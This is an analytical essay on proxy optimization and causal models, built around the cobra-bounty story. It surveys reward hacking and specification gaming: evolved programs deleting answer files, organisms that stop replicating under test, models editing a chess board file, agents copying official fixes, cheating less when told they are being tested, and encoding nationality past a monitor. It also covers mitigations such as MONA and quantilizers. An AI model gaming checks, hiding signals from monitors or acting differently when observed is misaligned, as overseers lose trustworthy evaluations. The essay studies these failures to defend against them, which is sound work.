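Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, explain the idea with aircraft that appear as identical blips on a radar screen. Any number of blips is consistent with any number of aircraft, so nobody knows how many aircraft there are. A fixed graph would need a maximum number of aircraft. An open-universe model has infinitely many variables, such as "the position of the 77th aircraft", which takes the value "undefined" if there is no 77th aircraft. An analyst can then ask what would have happened if there had been five more aircraft, without drawing a new graph.

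The bounty model can work the same way. Suppose the farms are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and farm k can raise a cobra for 1 + k/100 and opens if the bounty is higher than that. This one rule covers any number of farms. Under it, 199 farms open at a bounty of 3 and 399 open at a bounty of 5.

An infinite model needs restrictions to give definite answers. Ibeling and Icard assign each variable a whole-number time and let its mechanism use only variables with earlier times. A variable may depend on infinitely many others, but every chain of causes has a beginning. They also require the model to be computable, which means that one program can take the name of any variable and the values of the others, and compute the value that variable's mechanism gives.

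People often write such models as simulations instead of equations. A simulation is a program that writes a value for each variable only once. To intervene on a variable, we fix its value and ignore whatever the program tries to write there. Simulations can behave in ways that no SCM allows. For example, a program might detect that somebody has intervened and change its behavior, even if the intervention set the variable to the value it would have had anyway. Ibeling and Icard exclude these programs, along with any in which influence runs backward in time or an intervention leaves some variable without a value.

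They prove that the remaining simulations are equivalent to the computable equation models, meaning that every model of one kind has a counterpart of the other kind that gives the same result under every computable intervention. To turn equations into a simulation, we write a program that calculates the variables one by one. If a variable depends on an earlier one, the program calculates the earlier one first, and this can't go on forever because times are whole numbers. To turn a simulation into equations, we find the mechanism of X by fixing all the other variables, running the program and seeing what it writes for X.

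The theorem means that a modeler can write a program that generates variables as needed and still treat it as a causal model with well-defined interventions. Deciding whether a set of statements about interventions is consistent is no harder than it is for finite models, since both problems are NP-complete.

How well this answers the skeptic depends on the rule. The rule for farms handles an unknown number of things of a known kind, but Longo and colleagues' argument concerns new kinds of things. They accept that physics copes with cases like the farms, such as a gas with a varying number of particles, because the properties of each particle are known and only the number is missing.

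A broader rule can sometimes generate those too. Suppose the officials include a variable for the number of animals of each species that people keep in each type of place. With 20 species and 50 types of place, this rule produces 1,000 variables, including the number of cobras in sheds, so the officials would have had a variable for cobra farming before anyone thought of it. But the rule doesn't produce a variable for false entries in the clerk's ledger. To cover every scheme, the officials would need something like a rule that generates every possible program or every arrangement of matter.

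### When nobody can tell whether a route exists

As the rule becomes broader, the model becomes harder to check. Ibeling and Icard say that X influences Y if changing X changes Y under some setting of other variables. They remark that in rich models it may be undecidable whether one variable influences another, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case.

They don't spell out an example, but it is easy to construct one. Choose any computer program, and let X, Y and N be variables such that

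- Y = X if the program halts within N steps
- Y = 0 otherwise

For any X and N, we can calculate Y by running the program for N steps, so the model is computable. X influences Y if we can set N high enough for the program to halt. A method that could always determine whether X influences Y could therefore determine whether any given program ever halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

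Showing that X influences Y is easier than showing that it doesn't. If X influences Y, we can find out by trying N = 1, N = 2 and so on until the program halts. If it doesn't, the search never ends, and we may never know. A designer who wants a guarantee has to show that no route exists, whereas an optimizer needs to find only one.

This is a worst-case result and has little bearing on finite systems. If nobody can set N above a million, we can run the program for a million steps and see whether it halts. We can check any model with finitely many variables and values by trying every combination of settings, although 100 yes-or-no variables have about 10^30 combinations. For real machines, which have limited memory, the practical obstacle is therefore the amount of computation. Undecidability means only that no single method works for all programs. Programmers routinely prove that particular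 programs halt, and designers can choose to build systems for which such proofs are easy. The optimizer can't decide in general whether a route exists either.

### Revising a model after a surprise

People who can't list everything in advance can still revise their models when something unexpected happens. Economists study this as unawareness, which differs from uncertainty because a person who is unaware of an event has never considered it and so hasn't given it a probability.

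In 2013 Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, called reverse Bayesianism, for updating probabilities when people become aware of something new. The probabilities of the old possibilities all shrink by the same proportion, so the ratios among them stay the same. Suppose the officials explain a jump in deliveries by a large wild population (probability 0.6), better hunters (0.3) or counting errors (0.1). Then somebody mentions farms, and they give that explanation a probability of 0.5. The other three fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05.

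The rule doesn't determine how much probability the officials should assign to the new possibility, which is what they most need to know. Keeping the ratios fixed can also be unwise. Officials who learn that villagers are willing to breed snakes for the reward might reasonably become more suspicious of the clerks' figures than of the hunters' skill.

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, extend this line of work to causal models. They consider an agent who assigns probabilities to various SCMs, chooses the intervention that looks best, and observes what happens. Sometimes the agent sees something that is impossible under every model it gave a positive probability. It then can't update in the ordinary way, because that would mean dividing by zero. Halpern and colleagues therefore give the agent a fallback set of probabilities for each group of models, to use if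 the evidence leaves only that group.

They apply this to the cobra story, with a snake population of 0, 1 or 2 units. The Governor's utility falls by 2 for each unit of snakes and by 1 if he pays the bounty. Without a bounty, the population is 1 and utility is −2. The Governor is unaware of breeding and expects a bounty to reduce the population to 0, which would give a utility of −1. Instead, the population rises to 2 and utility falls to −5. The Governor's model can't explain this, so he adopts a fallback model that includes breeding, and withdraws the bounty.

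A wrong model survives if acting on it never exposes the mistake. Halpern and colleagues describe a tribe whose members pray every morning because they believe that the sun won't rise otherwise. Their model predicts that the sun will rise after they pray, and it does. Skipping the prayer once would refute the model, but the model predicts disaster if they skip it, so they never do. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the agent's best action given its beliefs produces no evidence that changes them. Officials who pay a bounty of 0.9 are in a similar position. Nobody farms at that price, so the officials will never learn from their figures whether their graph should include farms.

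If there is no randomness and the agent's fallbacks include the true model, the agent always reaches a steady state, because each change of mind eliminates at least one of finitely many models. With randomness, the agent may never settle. In another example, an agent chooses repeatedly between left and right and considers two models. In one model, right succeeds 75% of the time and left 50%. In the other, the figures are reversed. In fact, both succeed 50% of the time. If the agent starts with right and succeeds in 50 of its first 100 attempts, the evidence favors the model in which left is better by almost 2 million to 1. The agent then switches to left, the evidence gradually swings back, and the cycle repeats forever. Neither model rules out any single observation, so the agent never looks for a third.

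This theory describes how people recover from surprises better than how they might avoid them. The Governor learns about breeding only after the snakes have multiplied. Halpern and colleagues also assume that the true model never changes and that the possible models are all the acyclic ones on a fixed, finite set of variables. Whoever writes down the theory therefore has to include breeding among the variables, even if the Governor is unaware of it. An optimizer that keeps finding new routes could make each corrected model wrong in turn.

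Near the end of the paper they consider an agent who knows that there may be things it is unaware of. The agent can't describe these things, but it guesses the probability p that an action will lead to a surprise and the value v of being surprised. The value of the action is then

p × v + (1 − p) × (value if nothing surprising happens)

Suppose the officials can continue a familiar policy worth 10, with no chance of a surprise, or run a small trial of a new one, worth 8 if nothing surprising happens. They think the trial has a 10% chance of revealing something they hadn't considered. If the trial is worth v in that case, its expected value is 0.1v + 7.2, so they should run it if v is above 28. The formula gives them a reason to experiment even when their current model provides none, but both the 10% chance and v are guesses about something they can't yet describe.

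## Evidence on how optimizers depart from their designers' models

How seriously designers should take the skeptics' argument depends on how often they leave a usable route off their graph and what kind of route it is. The coverage calculation simply assumed that designers miss 0.5% of routes. Real cases show which routes people have observed optimizers finding, but they can't establish the true rate.

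### Evolved circuits and creatures

The best-known early cases come from evolutionary computation, in which a program makes random changes to a population of designs, keeps the ones that score best, and repeats. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used this method to configure a square of 100 logic cells on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit had to tell a low tone from a high one without using a clock. After several thousand generations it did so almost perfectly. Thompson then held cells at a constant value to see which ones affected the circuit's performance. Some did, even though no chain of connections led from them to the output.

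A causal graph drawn from the wiring has no path from those cells to the output, so holding them constant should have changed nothing. They probably affected their neighbors through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Chip designers work hard to suppress such effects, which is why a wiring diagram is normally an adequate graph. Thompson's procedure scored circuits only on their output, so depending on stray coupling did not lower a circuit's score.

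In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, described an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal by itself. One of the circuits that scored well was instead a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Adding this behavior to a causal diagram requires a new variable for the radio signals, whereas the coupling in Thompson's chip required only a new arrow between cells that were already on the diagram.

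*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects dozens of similar stories from researchers. When Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for moving fast, some grew into tall towers and fell over. A program that evolved repairs for faulty sorting code produced code that returned an empty list, because the tests checked only that nothing was out of order. Other evolved programs deleted the file that held the correct answers and received perfect scores. In a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board, one program made moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed.

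Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed the fast ones. The organisms evolved not to replicate when they received the test environment's inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly outside it.

### The dog and the barometer

These stories describe surprises after they happened. In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton (2020) instead built a small problem with a known causal graph and tested whether standard learning programs would make the mistake it was designed to induce.

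A dog in Scotland wants to go for a walk. High air pressure brings sun in the next period with probability 0.9, and low pressure brings rain with probability 0.9. The dog can't see the pressure, but it can see a barometer that is right 90% of the time. Going out without a coat gives a reward of 8 in the sun and −8 in the rain. The dog can also wait, or press a button that makes the barometer read "high" in the next period, and either action gives a reward of −1.

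If high and low pressure are equally likely, an undisturbed high reading means that the chance of sun is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

so going out without a coat is worth 8 × 0.82 − 8 × 0.18 = 5.12. After the dog presses the button, the reading contains no information, the chance of sun is 0.5, and going out without a coat is worth 0.

Ashton trained each of two algorithms ten times. One, A2C, always learned to wait for an undisturbed high reading, and earned 4.15 on average. The other, DQN, always learned to press the button if the reading was low and then go out without a coat, and earned 2.05. Both averages are close to the values expected from the figures above. A dog that waits gets 4.12, and one that presses gets 5.12 half the time and −1 otherwise, or 2.06 on average. When Ashton made the pressure visible, neither algorithm pressed the button. When he hid the pressure again but made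 it tend to persist from one period to the next, DQN pressed the button in all ten runs and A2C in none.

Ashton suspects that DQN fails because it learns from stored experiences that don't record earlier button presses, so rewards that follow genuine high readings get mixed up with losses that follow fake ones. He didn't test this explanation.

No structural change occurs in this experiment. Ashton's graph includes the button, the barometer and the weather, and it gives the right answer. The optimizer went wrong because it had learned the wrong relationships, and the error harmed only the optimizer.

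Ashton also mentions a program that learned its own model of the computer game *Doom* and practiced inside it. The program sometimes found strategies that worked only because of errors in the model, and these failed in the real game. The fixed model in this case was the optimizer's own rather than its designers'.

### A proxy that the optimizer could not reach

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model optimizes an imperfect reward model. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to stand in for human preferences. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimized language models against the smaller ones, and tracked the score from the large one.

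They found that the real score first rises and then falls. If d measures how far the optimized model has moved from its starting point, the real score when the optimizer simply picks the best of n responses is

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is back to 0 when d reaches 5. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000 and then tested it on values up to 60,000, where it still fitted well.

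In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, in which the optimizer actively manipulates the proxy, because they considered their models "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". They warned that their formulas might break down once models became capable of such strategies.

The design of the experiment was another reason. The language models could only write text, and a fixed reward model scored it, so the text was the only route to the score. A complete causal graph needed only two arrows, one from the text to each reward model. In this setup, a language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimized about as much as one with 1.2 billion. Current AI agents can run commands, read files and search the web, which gives them routes that a program restricted to writing text doesn't have, however capable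 it is. Some of the change since 2022 therefore comes from wider access as well as greater ability.

### Reward hacking in current models

A program is reward hacking when it raises its measured score by exploiting a flaw instead of doing the task. In a widely reported example, Palisade Research, an organization that tests AI for dangerous behavior, told language models to win at chess against an engine they couldn't beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's o3 model hacked the game in 88% of its runs, sometimes by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

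Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, provide the most detailed recent evidence. They audited 3,810 runs in which AI agents had passed tasks from five benchmarks. Language models judged each run, and a run counted as a violation only if the record showed how the agent had bypassed the task, that it had done so knowingly, and that this bore on its grade. The largest changes were on SWEBench Pro, where agents fix problems in real software projects:

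| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% |

For some tasks, the software project's change history still contained the official fix. Most violations involved an agent looking up that fix and copying it.

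The newest models copy the fix much less often, but the reason is unclear. A model that stops copying the fix may fail the task, which removes the task from the comparison. To account for this, Luo and colleagues limited Fable 5 to the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. Fable 5's copying rate was still 67%, against 11% for Fable 5.1. But they did not equalize the models' access to project histories and the internet, so they don't attribute the fall to better alignment.

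The companies' own tests also show lower rates in newer models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, covers a test on coding problems with no legitimate solution, where any pass must be a hack. Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of them, or 20% when its instructions discouraged hacking. The older Opus 4.6 hacked 45% and 37.5%, respectively. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that, in a test of difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model got past safeguards to finish users' tasks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

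Independent evaluators find large differences between developers in how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives an average rate of 8% across 25 scenarios for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same test. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

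A model that rarely cheats in a test may cheat more often in ordinary use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative. If they hold up, evaluators need to include an arrow in their causal graphs from signs of testing to the model's behavior, much as Ofria needed one for his digital organisms.

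Developers may be able to forecast reward hacking during training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses a score that researchers obtain by probing the model as it trains. The paper reports that versions that hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high score hacked 37% of the time 20 steps later. Versions that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had a low score reached only 25%. The score forecasts how much hacking will occur, but not which new ways of hacking a model will find.

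### Sorting the cases

Most of these designers never drew a causal graph, so sorting the cases means guessing what a careful designer would have drawn. The table includes three further cases. In one, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) attributes to the evaluation organization METR, models manipulated the timer that measured their programs' speed. Luo and colleagues describe the other two. One agent knew the first six characters of the correct answer and invented a constant that made its own answer start with them. Another agent found a second copy of a hidden test.

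| Case | Change to the designers' graph | Would a careful designer have drawn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's chip | New arrow between unconnected cells | Probably not |
| Evolved radio | New variable: signals from nearby computers | Probably not |
| Falling creatures | New arrow from height to speed | Yes |
| Empty list | None | Already implied by the test |
| Deleted answer file | New arrow from program to answer file | Yes |
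| Crashed opponents | New variable: opponents' memory | Perhaps |
| Organisms that stopped replicating | New arrow from test inputs to replication | Perhaps |
| Barometer button | None | Already drawn |
| Chess | New arrow from player's commands to stored board | Yes |
| Copied fix | New arrow from official fix to agent's answer | Yes |
| Invented constant | New arrow from hint to agent's answer | Yes |
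| Manipulated timer | Altered mechanism for recording time | Yes |
| Second copy of a hidden test | New variable: the copy | Yes |

Seven of the thirteen cases need only a new arrow between known variables, three need a new variable, one changes a mechanism, and two involve no structural change. None creates a feedback loop, perhaps because most of these tasks end before the designers can respond. Only the two hardware cases involved routes that a careful designer would probably have left out of the graph, and even in those cases, engineers already knew about coupling and interference as nuisances.

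This evidence suggests that when designers miss a particular route, it is usually of a familiar kind. Luo and colleagues similarly found that the new weaknesses agents exploited across model generations mostly fitted existing categories. This gives some support to the view that a larger fixed graph would be enough.

But recognizing a kind of route doesn't close every route of that kind. In the last case in the table, Luo and colleagues repaired a task by removing protected material from the project's history. Repeating the recorded exploit no longer worked, but in new attempts, one agent out of seven found a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere in the task's files. In another task, three models had downloaded the same robot description from different places, so Luo and colleagues cut off outside network access instead of blocking a single address. None of the nine new attempts reached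 the description, and one passed legitimately.

The counts also depend on how detailed the graph is. If the designers' graph didn't include the project's history, the copied fix would count as a new variable, and the totals would be six arrows and four variables. Hindsight is a bigger problem, because anyone who has just read that a program deleted the answer file will think the route was obvious, even though the researchers who built the test overlooked it.

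### What the evidence leaves out

Collections of anecdotes can't show how often optimizers depart from their designers' models. Lehman and colleagues gathered stories because they were surprising, and nobody knows how many experiments ended without a surprise. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from users of AI agents, and its classifier labels 217 of them as reward hacking. If those 217 came from 10,000 sessions, the rate would be about 2%, but if they came from 100 million, it would be about 0.0002%. According to the site, the reports are also not verified events.

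Benchmarks report violation rates, but their denominators differ. Luo and colleagues count a task as a violation if any passing attempt at it was a violation. If each passing attempt had an independent 10% chance of being a violation, a task with five passing attempts would have a 41% chance of being counted as one. *EvalSafetyGap* argues that researchers should not pool such rates, and that they should report what they counted, how many runs they made, whether the model could see the scoring code, how they decided what was a hack, and whether the behavior continued once they closed the loophole.

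Hacking rates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Luo and colleagues cite METR's finding that o3 hacked 30.4% of the time on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, possibly because the scoring code was easier to see in the first set. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that a model's hacking rate in one setting doesn't predict its rate in another.

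Nearly all the recent figures come from software, where people built and named every file and program. This makes the variables easier to list than in a workshop full of stray radio signals, let alone an economy. Most known routes are of familiar kinds, but this may reflect where researchers have looked.

Audits can also miss unfamiliar routes. Luo and colleagues scan for known weaknesses, such as access to project histories, and then have language models judge each run, including passing runs where the scan found nothing. The judges treat a pass as legitimate unless they find evidence against it, so a route that neither the scan nor the judges recognized would count as honest work. In a small human check, two of the researchers labeled 39 runs and agreed on a three-way classification for 31. The automated judges matched them on all 31.

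### A test that records the graph first

In a better test, designers would write down the variables and arrows in an environment and list the routes to the proxy before the optimizer starts, with no changes allowed afterward. Other researchers would then run optimizers of different strengths and record every distinct way the proxy rose. Judges who didn't know which optimizer had found a route would use rules agreed in advance to decide whether the original graph already contained the route, lacked an arrow, lacked a variable, or had the wrong mechanism.

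The time designers get to draw the graph should vary too, perhaps from a day for some teams to a month for others. If a larger fixed graph is enough, extra time should bring the share of routes missing from the graph close to zero, even for strong optimizers. If the skeptics are right, a substantial share should still be missing after a month, and stronger optimizers should find more of the missing routes. At least one environment should involve physical equipment, since both routes that a careful designer would probably have missed came from hardware.

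The test would need many independent routes. If an optimizer found 60 independent routes and all were on the graph, we could be 95% confident that the graph was missing fewer than 5% of the routes that such an optimizer finds. If the 60 routes were variations on six ideas, the evidence would be much weaker.

Researchers have already run parts of this test. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* plants known flaws in 21 games, so its designers have a list before any model plays. This measures how often models exploit the listed flaws, but not how many flaws are missing from the list. A deliberate search can find many flaws in advance. Luo and colleagues describe BenchJack, a program that looks for weaknesses in benchmarks before agents exploit them. It scored almost perfectly on nine of ten benchmarks without solving the intended tasks. They also cite a study in which 16% of 1,968 tasks were hackable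 from the task description alone.

An easy version of the test would finalize a list of weaknesses from a program like BenchJack before agents attempt the tasks, then compare the list with the violations that an audit finds. Luo and colleagues discuss searching in advance and auditing afterward as separate lines of research and report no such comparison.

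## Whether guarantees can hold without a list of routes

Even a thorough search for weaknesses can miss one, so designers want guarantees that don't depend on finding them all. Researchers have tried four ways to get such guarantees: removing the reward for long plans, writing contracts about payoffs instead of events, keeping the optimizer close to familiar behavior, and proving that a program has some property for every input. Each replaces the list of routes with an assumption about the world, and some of these assumptions are much easier to check than others.

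### Removing the reward for long plans

Farming cobras takes planning, because somebody has to spend money on snakes months before selling them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way of training programs so that such plans pay only if an overseer can see the point of them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the reward that follows it. In MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, an action gets credit for only two things:

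credit = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later on.

Suppose a program manages some land and can spend 5,000 in January to raise 5,000 cobras, which will bring in 15,000 in bounties in July. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the plan is worth 10,000. Under MONA, the January action is worth −5,000 plus the overseer's approval, and an overseer who sees no use for the cobras will give it little. The program therefore doesn't learn to farm cobras, even if the overseer has never thought of breeding them for a bounty.

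Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about this using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path leads from its decision through that variable to its utility. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, utility includes every later reward, so such paths run through all the later states and rewards. Under MONA, the utility of an action includes only the reward and approval at that step, so the agent can have an incentive to control only those and the state immediately after its action. It may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer, for example by pretending that the shed is for chickens.

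In one experiment, a language model reviewed loan applications in two steps. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the right decision agreed with the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and with nationality every time.

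Models trained the ordinary way encoded the applicant's nationality in the tone of their summaries. One summary described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably, but when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", the model described the same finances with suspicion. The monitor's penalties averaged below 0.002 out of 1, yet these models scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. MONA models scored about as well as is possible without that knowledge. Changing the nationality label greatly reduced the ordinary models' scores but made little difference to those of the MONA models.

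In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass. Models trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

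The last experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step, and the episode ended when the camera saw a box go in. An agent that first blocked the camera with a box could score with both boxes, which was worth doing if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't.

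The theorem depends on its diagram having no arrow from later events to the approval. In practice, the overseer has to judge an action without seeing how it turns out. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when this condition is broken. They had a model that was no longer learning make the loan decision, and used the result as the approval. The hidden signals came back, because that model responded to the tone of the summaries.

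Designers write the training code, so they can check this assumption more easily than they can list every route. But it may not stay true, because overseers who learn from experience which actions tend to precede high rewards will gradually start to approve of those actions. Kenton and colleagues found the same weakness in the recommender system that is rewarded for predicted clicks. Farquhar and colleagues describe that system as a special case of MONA.

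MONA also does not prevent single-step tricks. The programming model could write code that looks up the expected answer to each test, and a villager could buy a snake from a trader and deliver it the same day. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which gets harder as the optimizer becomes more capable.

Farquhar and colleagues state that, even for longer tricks, MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee good behavior. If the shed happens to contain 5,000 cobras in July, selling them pays at once. A model might also pursue long-term aims that it acquired elsewhere in its training.

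MONA's main drawback is that the program can't learn strategies whose value the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved of it. The drawback shrinks as the overseer's foresight improves. If the approval accurately predicts how much reward an expert would earn after each action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. If it accurately predicts what a perfect player would earn, MONA finds a perfect strategy. These results concern measured reward, which can still differ from the goal. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because people could still detect and fix most of those systems' reward hacks.

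### Contracts about payoffs

Economists have long studied a similar problem in contracts. Two parties can't describe everything that might happen, so their contract has gaps. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that the parties can still do as well as if they had described every event, provided they can assign probabilities to their possible future payoffs.

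A small example with invented numbers shows how this can work. A buyer will need a machine part next year. Nobody knows yet what the part will be, but both parties know that it will be worth either 10 or 14 to the buyer. They want the price to be 5 in the first case and 7 in the second. Next year both of them will know the value, but a court won't. They can't describe the part, so they agree on a procedure:

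- The buyer names the part and states its value. If the buyer states 14, the price is 7.
- If the buyer states 10, the seller can accept a price of 5 or challenge the statement.
- After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 6 and may buy the part for 12. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives both sums. If the buyer refuses, there is no sale, the seller also pays a fine of 6, and both fines go to charity.

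Suppose the part is worth 14 and the buyer states 10. If the seller challenges, the buyer will pay 12 for something worth 14, so the seller receives 18 and has good reason to challenge. The buyer ends up with 14 − 12 − 6 = −4, but would have had 7 by telling the truth. If the part is really worth 10, the buyer would refuse to pay 12 and the seller would lose 6, so the seller doesn't challenge. Both parties do best by being honest, even though the contract doesn't specify what the part is.

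The procedure works only if the parties stick to it. Suppose the part is worth 14, and a lying buyer refuses to pay 12. Both sides would gain by ignoring the contract and trading at, say, 7. The seller would then get 7 − 6 = 1, which is less than the 5 from accepting the lie. A seller who expects this won't challenge the lie, so it succeeds.

Maskin and Tirole accept that their general result requires the parties to commit not to renegotiate, though they find that it survives renegotiation if the parties are risk averse. Oliver Hart and John Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model intended to put incomplete contracts on a rigorous footing. Tirole (1999) describes a tension in the usual theory, which assumes that people are rational and yet find it too costly to write complete contracts.

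A textbook supplement from the Japanese publisher Yuhikaku raises the more practical objection that nobody seems to use such procedures. It suggests that the simplest remedy is to assume less rationality, and describes Hart's later theory, in which a seller who feels cheated by the agreed price may deliberately supply worse goods.

For the snake bounty, a contract about payoffs would reward villagers for a smaller wild cobra population, however they achieved it. Farming cobras would then earn nothing, even if officials had never thought of it. But somebody has to know how many wild cobras there are, and people usually use a proxy because they can't observe the goal. The officials would also have to foresee the range of outcomes. They believed the district had 10,000 cobras and that a bounty could only reduce the number, so they would have given no probability to a population of 13,500.

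The procedure for the machine part has a similar limitation. A buyer who can't tell whether a part is worth 10 or 14 doesn't know whether to pay 12. People who rely on an AI that knows more than they do may often be in the same position.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) draw a different lesson from this literature in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, where they compare a badly specified reward to an incomplete contract. As *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) summarizes their argument, alignment would ideally be a complete contingent contract, which covers every eventuality. Human contracts fall far short of this and still work, because laws and customs fill the gaps. For example, a clerk who records snake deliveries doesn't need a clause that forbids making up deliveries. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that connects its instructions to such laws and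 customs, as people do.

This approach could cover routes that nobody has listed, since a judge can decide that a farmed snake doesn't qualify for the bounty even if the rules never mentioned farms. But the AI would need to both know the norms and be disposed to follow them. The villagers presumably knew what the bounty was for, and they farmed snakes anyway. If the AI isn't disposed to follow the norms, the judge can act only after somebody has noticed a violation.

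### Staying close to familiar behavior

A quantilizer is a program that pursues a proxy only moderately. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the idea in 2015. The designers start with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some familiar behavior, such as that of human workers. The program ranks the actions by their proxy scores, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a share q of the total base probability, and chooses among them at random in proportion to their base probabilities.

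Let B(a) be the base probability of an action a. The actions that the program keeps have a total base probability of q, so the program chooses each of them with probability B(a)/q and never chooses the others. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If we add this up over all the harmful actions, we get

P(harm under the quantilizer) ≤ P(harm under base behavior) / q

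If the base behavior takes a harmful route with probability one in a million, and the program samples from the top 1%, it takes a harmful route with probability at most

0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in ten thousand. This worst case occurs when every harmful action ranks in the top 1%. The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful, and the bound leaves no neighboring strategy for the program to switch to when they block one.

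Picking the best of n random responses, as Gao and colleagues did in their experiments on reward models, has a similar bound. The chosen response can be harmful only if at least one of the n is, so the probability of harm is at most n times the base probability. If the base probability is one in a million, the best of 100 responses has at most a 0.01% chance of being harmful, and the best of 60,000 has at most a 6% chance.

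Developers more often keep a model near its starting point by penalizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one for each action the model takes. This penalty protects much less against rare disasters. A quantilizer that uses the top 1% has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. Another model with the same divergence could take the one-in-a-million harmful route 38% of the time, if nearly all of its change from the starting point were concentrated on that route. Farquhar and colleagues likewise object that this measure isn't directly connected to danger.

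The quantilizer's bound is useful only if the base behavior is very safe. If 1% of villagers farm cobras during the bounty, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of their behavior might farm every time, because the bound on its probability of farming is 0.01 / 0.01 = 1. A base distribution from before the bounty would be better, since almost nobody had a reason to farm then.

The bound also weakens with repetition. A person who makes 10,000 decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, has about a 1% chance of causing harm at least once. If the quantilizer multiplies each of those chances by 100, its worst case is about 63%. If a harmful plan takes three steps and the quantilizer chooses each step separately, it can multiply the plan's probability by 100 three times, so a one-in-a-million plan could become certain. Designers can avoid this by having the quantilizer choose whole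 plans at once, but they then need a base distribution over whole plans.

Someone also has to establish that the base probability is as low as one in a million. Researchers can be 95% confident of this if they observe 3 million independent actions without harm. If developers use a language model to imitate the workers, they have to test the model too, because it may cause harm more often than the workers do. Farquhar and colleagues consider it difficult to choose the right base distribution or the right share q.

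The observations must also come from similar conditions. One villager who keeps a few cobras may do no harm, but a program that gives every villager in the district the same advice could create thousands of cobra farms. The bound limits the probability of an action, but not how much worse the action becomes when everyone takes it.

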